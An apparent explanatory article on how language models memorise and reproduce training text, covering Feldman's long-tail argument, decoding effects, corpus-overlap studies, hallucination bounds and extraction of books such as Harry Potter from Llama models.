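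A model that learns only patterns shared by several sentences has to guess the district of a village that appears in just one, and it will be right one time in ten. The benefit of memorising that one sentence depends on how often the village will come up again. On average, a village that appeared exactly once will come up 0.47 times in the next 50,000 sentences. For the rarest villages the average is only 0.09, so memorising them brings little benefit. But one sentence can't show whether a village is fairly rare or extremely rare, so the model has to memorise all the villages that appeared once to get the useful cases.

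For these frequencies, Feldman's calculation gives a lowest possible error rate of about 15% on new sentences, because the training set never mentions some of the villages. A model that does not memorise villages seen once has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. This increase would be negligible if every village were either common or so rare that it hardly ever came up twice. The argument therefore depends on a long tail, meaning many rare cases that together make up a good part of the data.

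The same reasoning applies to mistakes. If the only sentence about a village gives the wrong district, the model should memorise it, because there is no better evidence. If 99 sentences give one district and one sentence gives another, the model should ignore the exception. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and useful examples of a rare kind look statistically the same during training. A method that discards mislabelled examples will therefore also discard some of the useful ones.

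#### What Feldman means by memorising

Feldman defines how much a model memorises an example as the probability that it labels the example correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. For a village seen once, the difference is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For a village with a hundred correct sentences, it is about zero for each sentence, because the other 99 are enough to learn the district.

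A model can memorise a label in this sense without being able to repeat the sentence that contained it. Identifying one of ten districts takes only 3.3 bits of information, while the exact wording of a sentence may take far more. Averaged over many training sets, Feldman's measure equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. Some of the gap usually attributed to overfitting could therefore come from necessary memorisation.

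#### Tests of the argument

Feldman cites indirect evidence from differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any one example can change the model. Networks trained this way correctly identified 98% of handwritten digits and 82.7% of photographed house numbers, while the same networks trained without it reached 99.2% and 92.8%. These methods also add random noise, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the noise rather than the lack of memorisation.

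A more direct test is to remove examples from the training set, train again and see which predictions on new examples get worse. Feldman and Zhang ran experiments of this kind on image classifiers in 2020, and the results supported the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). The survey also reports support from language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of the theory in natural language processing. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions depend on individual training examples.

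These tests don't show that every memorised example is useful. *SoK* notes that models tend to memorise all examples from the long tail, but only some of these noticeably affect any prediction on the test set. According to the survey, memorising errors can also make a model worse when the training data contains many of them. The survey adds that it is unclear how far some of the mathematical proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets.

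*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorised rare examples can also handle new cases that combine their features. For instance, if the village model had learned the village's district from one sentence, and had also learned which bus company runs in each district, it could answer a question about which company serves the village.

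### When a memorised detail helps

The long-tail argument and the experiments on repetition can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because a training text contains some details that help predict new text and others that don't. A village's district will be the same the next time the village comes up, so memorising it lowers the loss on new text. But if a letter calls the village's church "pretty" rather than "charming", knowing that barely helps a model predict the wording of other letters, so memorising the adjective lowers only the training loss. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a detail will recur, so ordinary training favours memorising both equally.

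The two lines of research also measure success differently. Feldman counts wrong answers, whereas cross-entropy loss also punishes a model for being too sure of the right ones. Suppose that a model has seen a certain continuation once, that it is correct in 75% of similar new contexts, and that there is only one alternative:

| Probability given to the continuation | Training loss (nats) | Expected loss on new text (nats) |
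|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (nothing memorised) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.655 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.159 |

A model that memorises the continuation and gives it a probability of 0.75 predicts new text better than one that memorises nothing, but a model that gives it 0.99 predicts new text much worse. If each epoch moves the model further down the table, the held-out loss falls and then rises, as it did in the experiments. The most probable answer is the same in the last three rows, so counting wrong answers would not distinguish them.

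*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) found that language models can memorise part of their training text exactly before they overfit. Overfitting is a rise in the average loss on new text, so a model can store a licence notice word for word while its predictions on other text keep improving.

The held-out loss is also a poor guide to how well the model predicts rare facts, because it is an average. In the village example, suppose each sentence has 20 tokens and one village appears once in 50,000 sentences. If the model's predictions of that village's district become no better than guessing again, its average loss rises by about two millionths of a nat per token. Strong weight decay could erase many such facts and still lower the average loss, if it prevented enough overconfidence elsewhere. Feldman likewise expects limits on memorisation to harm predictions about rare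 groups most.

One pair of runs by Lovelace and colleagues suggests such a trade-off. Both models had about 350 million parameters and trained for six epochs on the same 250 million tokens. The one with strong weight decay had a slightly lower perplexity on new text (22.9 against 23.4) but was worse at predicting the answers to questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a loss of 1.86 bits per byte against 1.76. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of small models. In the comparisons at larger budgets, the models with strong weight decay did better on the same questions, though the models compared usually also differed in size and number of epochs.

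## How generated text differs from training text

A model can predict its training text well and still almost never repeat it. Loss is an average over tokens, but an exact copy requires every token to be correct. In the earlier example, a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% reproduced a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts.

In general, the chance of an exact copy is e raised to minus the model's total loss on the passage. For 100 tokens and plain sampling, it works out as follows:

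| Average loss (nats per token) | Average probability of the correct token | Chance of an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | about 1 in 10^87 |
| 1 | 37% | about 1 in 10^43 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 90% |

A model has at least an even chance of copying a passage exactly only if its total loss on the passage is at most 0.69 nats, whether the passage has 50 tokens or 5,000. A longer passage therefore requires the model to be more certain of each token, on average.

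A model can memorise a lot about a passage without ever generating it. Suppose a good general model has a loss of 2 nats per token on a 100-token passage, and another model, trained on the passage, has a loss of 1. The second model has memorised 100 nats, or 144 bits, about the passage, but its chance of generating the whole passage by sampling is still only about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

### Too many possible continuations

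Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would rarely copy its training data. If a source has 2 nats of uncertainty per token, 100 tokens have 200 nats, and the source spreads nearly all of its probability over roughly e^200, or 10^87, different continuations. The model samples from the same continuations. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion passages of this length, so the chance that a generated passage matches any of them is less than one in 10^73.

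This calculation treats all text as equally unpredictable, but some text is much easier to predict. A licence notice that occurs thousands of times in the training set may have a loss of only 0.01 nats per token once it has begun, which gives the model a good chance of completing 100 tokens of it exactly. Exact copies should therefore be rare overall and concentrated in a few texts that the model predicts with near certainty.

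### Why greedy decoding does not restore the training text

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token at each position more probable. Whether this helps a model reproduce a passage depends on how often the passage contains the model's most probable token. Suppose there are two 100-token training passages, and only two tokens are possible at each position. In passage A, the correct token has a probability of 90% at every position. Passage B is the same except at five positions, where the correct token has a probability of 40% and the other token has 60%.

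| Temperature | Chance of passage A | Chance of passage B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027% | 0.00005% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.086% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.00000014% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 |

For passage B, the chance rises until the temperature is about 0.4 and then falls sharply. Greedy decoding diverges from the passage at the first of the five positions. After that, the context differs from the training text, so the later tokens may differ too. Ordinary writing has many such positions, because people often choose a word other than the most likely one.

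The most probable continuation also differs from a typical one. In the food example, a page of a hundred sentences has about ten that end in "cold", but greedy decoding produces a page with none. Longer texts can get stuck in loops, because a phrase that has just occurred twice becomes more likely to recur and no random draw interrupts the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to this repetition in 2020, and later work found that the amount depends strongly on the decoding method (reviewed in Tanaka-Ishii, 2026, *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*).

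Merrill and colleagues measured how decoding affects copying in Pythia-12B, a public 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. With plain sampling, 93% of the 10-token strings it generated were absent from the Pile. At temperature 0.5, the figure fell to 71%, and one 1,000-token text contained a 983-token match. Greedy decoding lowered the figure slightly further, to 69%, but its longest match was only 19 tokens.

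One would expect this pattern from the two passages, although the evidence on greedy decoding is thin. Greedy decoding always gives the same text from the same starting point, and the model started from an empty prompt, so the result describes a single document. Beam search, which follows several candidate continuations and keeps those with the highest total probability, is also deterministic. With eight candidates, its one document contained a 408-token string from the Pile. Removing randomness can therefore cause a model to reproduce memorised text as well as prevent it from doing so.

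### Predicting human text and continuing its own

In training, the context is always real text. When a model generates, its own earlier tokens make up more and more of the context, and any mistake stays in the context. Suppose each generated token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake. About 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts will then contain at least one. After a mistake, the model has to continue text that nobody would have written, which it had little practice doing in training.

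In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared each model's loss on human text with the entropy of its predictions as it continued its own output. The two would be equal if the model exactly matched the distribution of the human text. They tested 19 base models (models without fine-tuning), with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 more.

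As the texts grew longer, the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but their uncertainty (entropy) on their own text kept rising. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty nearly equals its loss at long contexts, but they measured both on human text. A model can be well calibrated on human text and still become too uncertain on its own output.

The drift can start from very small errors. According to a theorem Cao and colleagues take from earlier work, if a model's probabilities diverge from the true ones by ε nats per token, its entropy at step t can differ from its loss by up to ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.001, that allows a gap of about 1 nat at the thousandth token. This is a worst case, and the gap in real models may be much smaller.

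#### Why size barely helps

Cao and colleagues explain the effect of scale with a toy model in which a text goes off course whenever the language model generates a token that occurred only once in training. They assume that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of generating a token seen only once then scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens.

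At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so more data does not help. Further training text makes some rare tokens familiar but introduces new ones just as fast. At α = 1.5 the rare tokens have less total probability, and the chance falls as training data grows.

They then estimated α for each kind of text and fitted how the gap between entropy and loss changes as models grow. The toy model predicts the same exponent for model size as for data if the two grow in proportion.

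| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

A model 100 times larger still has 63% of the original gap if the exponent is −0.1, and 22% if it is −0.33. Larger models therefore predict human prose much better but are only slightly better at continuing their own. The order of the three datasets agrees with the toy model, but three are too few to establish the relationship, and code differs from prose in many other ways. The newer families (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) also improved more with size than the older ones (Llama 2 and Pythia), possibly because of changes in their training data.

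Lowering the temperature reduces the drift by making rare tokens rarer. It also raises the loss on human text, because people use unusual words. The temperature at which entropy matched loss was about the same for small and large models, which may be why developers use similar settings for both.

Cao and colleagues prove that a different adjustment could remove the drift without raising the loss. This adjustment would lower a token's probability if choosing it would lead to a more uncertain continuation. Their procedure isn't practical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, but the proof suggests that a model can achieve low loss without the drift.

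### Counting overlaps with the training corpus

Searching the training corpus can test whether long exact copies are as rare as theory suggests. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) ran this search for three small networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia and for GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each model continued 1,000 held-out documents by top-k sampling with k = 40. The real continuations of the same documents served as the human baseline.

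Merrill and colleagues used plain sampling to generate 500 texts of 1,000 tokens each from Pythia-12B, with no prompt. Their main human baseline was scientific papers and Reddit posts written after the Pile's cutoff date. The rows for McCoy and colleagues show figures for the Wikipedia models.

| Study | Length of string | New in model output | New in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
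| McCoy and colleagues | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The studies seem to disagree about when models are more original than people. McCoy and colleagues found models less original in short strings and more original in strings of more than six words. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse, and suggest that the results may differ because their model and corpus were larger.

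Differences in design could also explain much of it. Top-k sampling discards rare tokens, which removes many unusual word pairs. When Merrill and colleagues restricted Pythia's sampling, its output became less original than human text in short strings as well as long ones.

For long strings, whether a model's output looks more or less original than human writing depends on which human text is used for comparison. Held-out text from the same collection as the training set shares duplicated passages with it, which makes human writing look less original than it is. Pythia-12B's output was more original than the Pile's own validation set at every length, which for long strings agrees with the earlier study. The conclusion that models repeat long strings more often than people do is more convincing because it comes from a comparison with text written after the training cutoff, which is a better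 baseline.

Both studies also found a few very long copies. Several GPT-2 outputs of over 1,000 words appeared in full in its training set. All three Wikipedia models generated the same 100-word string, which occurs 56 times in their training text, in formulaic articles about a yearly rowing race. Pythia-12B's longest match was 376 tokens, compared with 66 in the human text.

Larger Pythia models copied more from their training data, the Pile. For each generated token, Merrill and colleagues found the longest string ending at that token that also occurs in the Pile. The average length was 4.2 tokens for the model with 70 million parameters and 6.2 for the one with 12 billion, compared with 4.7 for human text. McCoy and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on copying, but their models were much smaller.

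#### Chatbots and ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog or a tutorial, to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini. Because the companies behind these models don't publish their training data, the researchers compared the outputs with 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022 instead. They measured the share of output characters that belong to an exact match of at least 50 characters, roughly ten words of English.

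The average share ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27%. Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Six of the nine longest matches the study examined contained code.

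Texts that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped less, and more than half had no match at all. Film reviews were an exception, with an average overlap of more than 7%. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 122 were copies of older reviews.

Some matches between generated text and training text come from memorisation and others from common phrasing. One Llama output contained "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people could write independently. To separate the two causes, one study compared generated news articles about events before and after each model's training cutoff. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Both sets of articles have the same style, so much of the difference probably comes from memorised text.

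Telling the Llama models not to reproduce existing text cut their average overlap from about 16% to 6%, but models still sometimes produced matches of 600 to 700 characters. The models in this study are two years old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

### What exact matches miss

A search for exact strings counts a lightly edited copy as new. If a model copied a page but changed every twentieth word, 95% of the words would be the same, but the longest match would be 19 words, so a search for 50-word strings would find nothing. The search also misses paraphrases, translations and borrowed plots. Merrill and colleagues therefore regard the share of new strings as an upper limit on how new the content is.

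A high share of new strings isn't always a good sign, since random nonsense would score close to 100%. McCoy and colleagues found that every change in decoding that made the output more original also made it worse, as measured by another language model's loss on it. This measure is imperfect because repetitive text also has a low loss.

When parsed automatically, 74% of the sentences generated by one model trained on Wikipedia had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence has. The model was evidently doing more than putting new words into stored sentence patterns. GPT-2 also formed new words, such as "IKEA-ness".

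Comparing a text with a corpus also does not measure how the text reuses its own phrases. Tanaka-Ishii compared 400 long texts by four GPT models with novels of matching length, counting repeated sequences of every length within each text. In "banana", for example, "an" and "na" each occur twice, so each counts as one repeat. The variety of sequences grew with their length at a rate that was stable across the novels but shifted systematically with model size in the generated texts. A generated text could therefore differ from human writing in this way even if it contained no copied passages.

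### Why new statements are sometimes false

A model that generates new sentences will also generate new claims, and some of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts well will unavoidably make such errors about arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern reveals, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

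The argument begins with the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. Suppose the statements in a training set are drawn independently from a source. The last statement drawn differs from all the earlier ones exactly when it occurs once in the whole set. Because the order of drawing is random, the chance of this equals the expected share of statements that occur once. That share is therefore a good estimate of how often the next statement from the source will be missing from the training set.

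In the earlier example of villages and districts, 17% of the training sentences named a village that appeared nowhere else, so about 17% of new sentences will name a village that the training set never mentioned. If a model knows the villages' names from an index and writes about unmentioned villages as often as the source does, it has to guess their districts. It guesses right one time in ten, so about 15% of its sentences are false, even though every training sentence was true. With birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each person, nearly all of the guesses would be false.

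Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound:

Rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Here calibration applies to whole statements. Among statements that the model generates with a given probability, the average probability in the source must be the same. The small terms shrink when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. The proof makes four assumptions:

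- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The first two assumptions simplify the mathematics, and dropping them would hardly help a model, since errors in the training data only add to the problem. The last assumption matters much more, because it means the model can't learn anything that distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods.

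#### Where the bound applies

The bound does not apply to facts that occur many times in training, or to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications are mentioned in several places, so it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent references. Models have invented them anyway, perhaps because of limited capacity.

A model can also avoid the bound by predicting badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model makes no false statements if it only reproduces random training documents that are all true, or if it always answers "I don't know". But both kinds of model have very high losses on new text.

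The same work explains why training leads towards calibration. If a model gives its more probable statements too much probability as a group, scaling that group down and the others up would lower the expected loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss should not have this error. Here the loss is measured on fresh text from the source. The argument no longer holds if a model trains repeatedly on the same documents, because reciting them lowers the training loss.

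*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues do not regard this as inevitable for finished products, because later training can teach a model to abstain, although that training makes the model less well calibrated.

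#### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between facts seen once and false output on data for which they knew every true statement. They used 10,000 statements about films to train simple models that predict each word from the previous one. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to 50%. False output rose only half as much as the share of facts seen once, but miscalibration also rose, which reduces the lower bound on false output.

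Deliberately repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, in these models and in fine-tuned transformers, reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings tested. The extra copies make the model overconfident about statements it has already seen, so it generates fewer new ones.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the result doesn't require calibration. Under the same assumptions about the world, a model that gives any substantial probability to unseen statements will almost certainly give some to false ones, however it arrived at its probabilities. They also point out that the framework doesn't define truth independently of the source. A statement counts as a fact if the source could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating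 whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia's source would never produce, even if it were true.

A more serious objection is to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) observes that this leaves almost no probability for new, correct statements. The assumption may hold for birthdays, but it can't hold for chemistry, where known compounds make some untested formulas far more plausible than others.

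Their version adds a group of plausible candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one in two, a model that draws from the group makes one new true statement for every false one. If it is one in five, the model makes four false statements for every new true one. The share of facts seen once in training then limits how many new true statements a model can make and also raises the number of false ones.

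Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted the proposals that exactly matched results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both fields, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, so repetition that reduces false statements may also reduce some true new ones.

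## How much training text released models reproduce

Exact copies are rare when a model answers an ordinary request but much more common when the prompt comes from a training text. Researchers usually test this on models with publicly available parameters, because they can then calculate how likely a model is to continue a passage exactly. Models don't reproduce most passages exactly, but they can reproduce passages from almost every part of a few books. One model generated nearly a whole novel from its first few words.

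### Two versions of the test

The standard extraction test (50 tokens of training text as the prompt, the next 50 as the target) uses greedy decoding, so it can miss passages that the model has largely memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. With top-k sampling (k = 40), Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of producing the exact target. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, so the standard test counts the passage as not extracted.

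The probabilistic test calculates this chance directly and usually requires it to be at least 0.1%. Researchers run all 100 tokens through the model once and read off the probabilities of the last 50. They don't generate any text, so the test takes about as much computation as a single greedy attempt.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

In their study of 200 books and 14 models, Cooper and colleagues applied the probabilistic test to passages starting every ten characters in each book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

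Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages drawn at random from Books3, but this average hides large differences between books. To measure them, Cooper and colleagues calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one target with a given chance of exact reproduction. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

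| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% chance or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Coverage tends to be higher than the share of random passages that pass, because each character lies in about 20 overlapping targets and counts as covered if any one of them passes. But this overlap could raise 0.6% to roughly 12% at most, so it can't explain a coverage of 91%.

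For Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even at the 0.1% minimum. Many others were above 10%, and a few were close to 100%. Half of the sample was hand-picked, so these proportions don't apply to Books3 as a whole.

Every coverage test starts from 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't show that a model can produce a book in one continuous run. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the novel's first line. The model then continued from its own output, 50 tokens at a time, using beam search with eight candidates. It tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading when it did.

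The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. Long generated texts usually become less like human writing as they go on, but this one did not, presumably because the model gave each next token a probability close to 1. Beam search is deterministic, so the same prompt produces the same copy each time.

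Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the method also recovered hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence. The method failed on *Sandman Slim*, but when prompted with that book's opening sentences, the model generated text that named the hero, James Stark, who was not named in the prompt. The model had evidently learned something about the book without memorising its wording.

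### Nearly exact copies

A test for exact copies misses a passage that differs from the original by a single comma. Cooper and colleagues therefore also counted continuations within five edits of the 50-token target in their study of *The Great Gatsby* and other texts, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

There are too many of these continuations to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion possibilities, so the researchers ran a form of beam search with 20 candidates and added up the probabilities of the nearly exact copies it found. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss some copies. For the *Gatsby* passage with a 14.3% chance of exact reproduction, the chance of a nearly exact copy was at least 71.6%.

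They then compared four ways of testing OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data:

| Test | Exact copies | At most five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The highest rate is four times the lowest, for the same model and passages. A percentage of "memorised" text therefore means little without a description of the test. All four rates were close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff.

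Many of the edits are trivial. In one *Gatsby* passage, the only difference was a space after a dash, and Llama 2 70B had a 78% chance of producing that version. The model may have trained on several editions of the novel, or it may have learned common variations in punctuation.

For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the test only when near matches counted. For 80% of them, the calculated chance of an exact copy was zero. Top-k sampling discards every token outside the 40 most probable, so a single unusual token in a passage is enough to reduce its probability to zero.

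### What makes a text easier to reproduce

#### Duplication

*Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that repeating a text in the training data makes a model much more likely to memorise it. The book study also suggests this, because the seven largest models, from four developers, all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that are widely copied online.

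Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas contain well-known quotations that Phi 4 had probably trained on from other sources, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

Duplication probably also explains why a bestseller like *Harry Potter* is much easier to extract than *Sandman Slim*. But without the full training data, outsiders can't count how many copies and excerpts of each book Llama trained on.

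#### Model size

Larger models usually reproduce more. If nearly exact copies count, Llama 2 could reproduce 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* at 7 billion parameters, 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, which is almost two-fifths of the passages tested. Most of the passages that only the largest model could reproduce were unlikely to be copied exactly, so a test for exact matches misses more of what large models have memorised.

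Models of similar size differ widely in how much they reproduce, so size can't be the whole explanation. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage at the 0.1% minimum was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models also tend to memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size, so the choice of training data and the training method must matter too. A novel would take up only about a millionth of the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model, so limited capacity doesn't prevent such a model from memorising a single book.

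#### Prompt length

A longer prompt can reveal memorisation that a shorter one does not. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The extra context may help the model identify the passage, or give it more of the memorised text to build on.

The gains become smaller as prompts get longer, and some passages never pass the test. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a stretch of about 45,000 characters mostly failed at every prompt length up to 800 tokens. For a novel published after the training cutoff, coverage remained at zero with longer prompts, apart from the copyright notice, so a long prompt doesn't make unseen prose predictable enough to pass.

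#### Entropy of the text

Text with a small or repetitive vocabulary is also easier to reproduce. Huang and colleagues gave models 100 tokens of training text and counted the edits needed to turn the next 50 generated tokens into the real ones. They left out cases where the answer largely repeated the prompt.

They then grouped the passages by number of edits, pooled the real tokens in each group and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies. For OLMo 2 7B, the fitted line was

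Entropy in bits = 3.72 + 0.142 × number of edits

The line rises from 3.7 bits for exact copies to 10.8 bits for continuations with 50 edits. The correlation was 0.945, and above 0.9 for several other models.

This relationship between groups is much weaker for individual passages, where the correlation was only about 0.6, so entropy accounts for roughly a third of the variation. The measure also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a familiar sentence from an unusual one made of the same words. It is more useful for explaining why models reproduce licence notices and lists than why they reproduce one novel and not another.

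### Does reproduction prove memorisation?

A model might complete a passage correctly because the passage is easy to predict. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates and gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token pieces. Models trained on a very small set completed every piece from it. Models trained on the largest sets did almost exactly as well on unseen pieces as on training pieces, so predictability was enough to explain their successes.

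The experiments also show that extraction can miss memorisation. Some models completed none of their training pieces, yet a test based on loss still separated training pieces from new ones almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.97.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and found about 152,000 passages for which greedy decoding reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then removed these passages from the training set, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

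The result depended on how thoroughly they removed the passages. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with any passage, it completed about 1%. The share of passages the models still completed was fairly stable across sizes from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

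Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the surviving passages and searched the original training set for similar text. Each time, they found near-duplicates that had escaped the filter. With the strictest filter, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a distinctive unseen passage by itself.

These results make it harder to prove that one exact document was in the training data, because a slightly different copy could have had the same effect. They are a much weaker objection to the claim that the model has memorised the wording.

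### Comparing training text with unseen text

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reply that reproduction is evidence of memorisation only if a model is more likely to reproduce training text than comparable new text. They propose applying the same test to training passages and to control passages that the model cannot have trained on, matched for source, format and length.

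A training passage counts as memorised if very few controls score as high as it does. For a training passage and N controls, the calculation is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls, a passage that only four controls match or beat has p = 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose the researcher calls a passage memorised only if p is at most 0.1%. A new passage as typical as the controls would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of wrongly calling it memorised would be at most 0.1%.

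They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and on 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its training cutoff. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the model continued it by greedy decoding:

| Length of target | Exact copies of training text | False-positive rate from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The false-positive rates include the extra 1 in the formula, so 1.84% corresponds to 91 of the 5,000 unseen passages and 0.04% to one. The text of that passage turned out to be in the training data already.

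For ten-token targets, the reproduction rate on unseen text is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate on training text. A study that tested only training passages would attribute all of those successes to memorisation. The comparison can't show which successes were due to predictability, but it shows that a ten-token match is weak evidence of memorisation. A 50-token match is much stronger evidence, although fewer passages produce one.

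The probabilistic version of the test finds more. After subtracting the false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold was 2.64% for 50-token targets and 1.06% for ten-token targets. The order reverses because short targets are often predictable even in unseen text, so a ten-token target needs a very high probability to stand out, while a long one can stand out at a very low probability.

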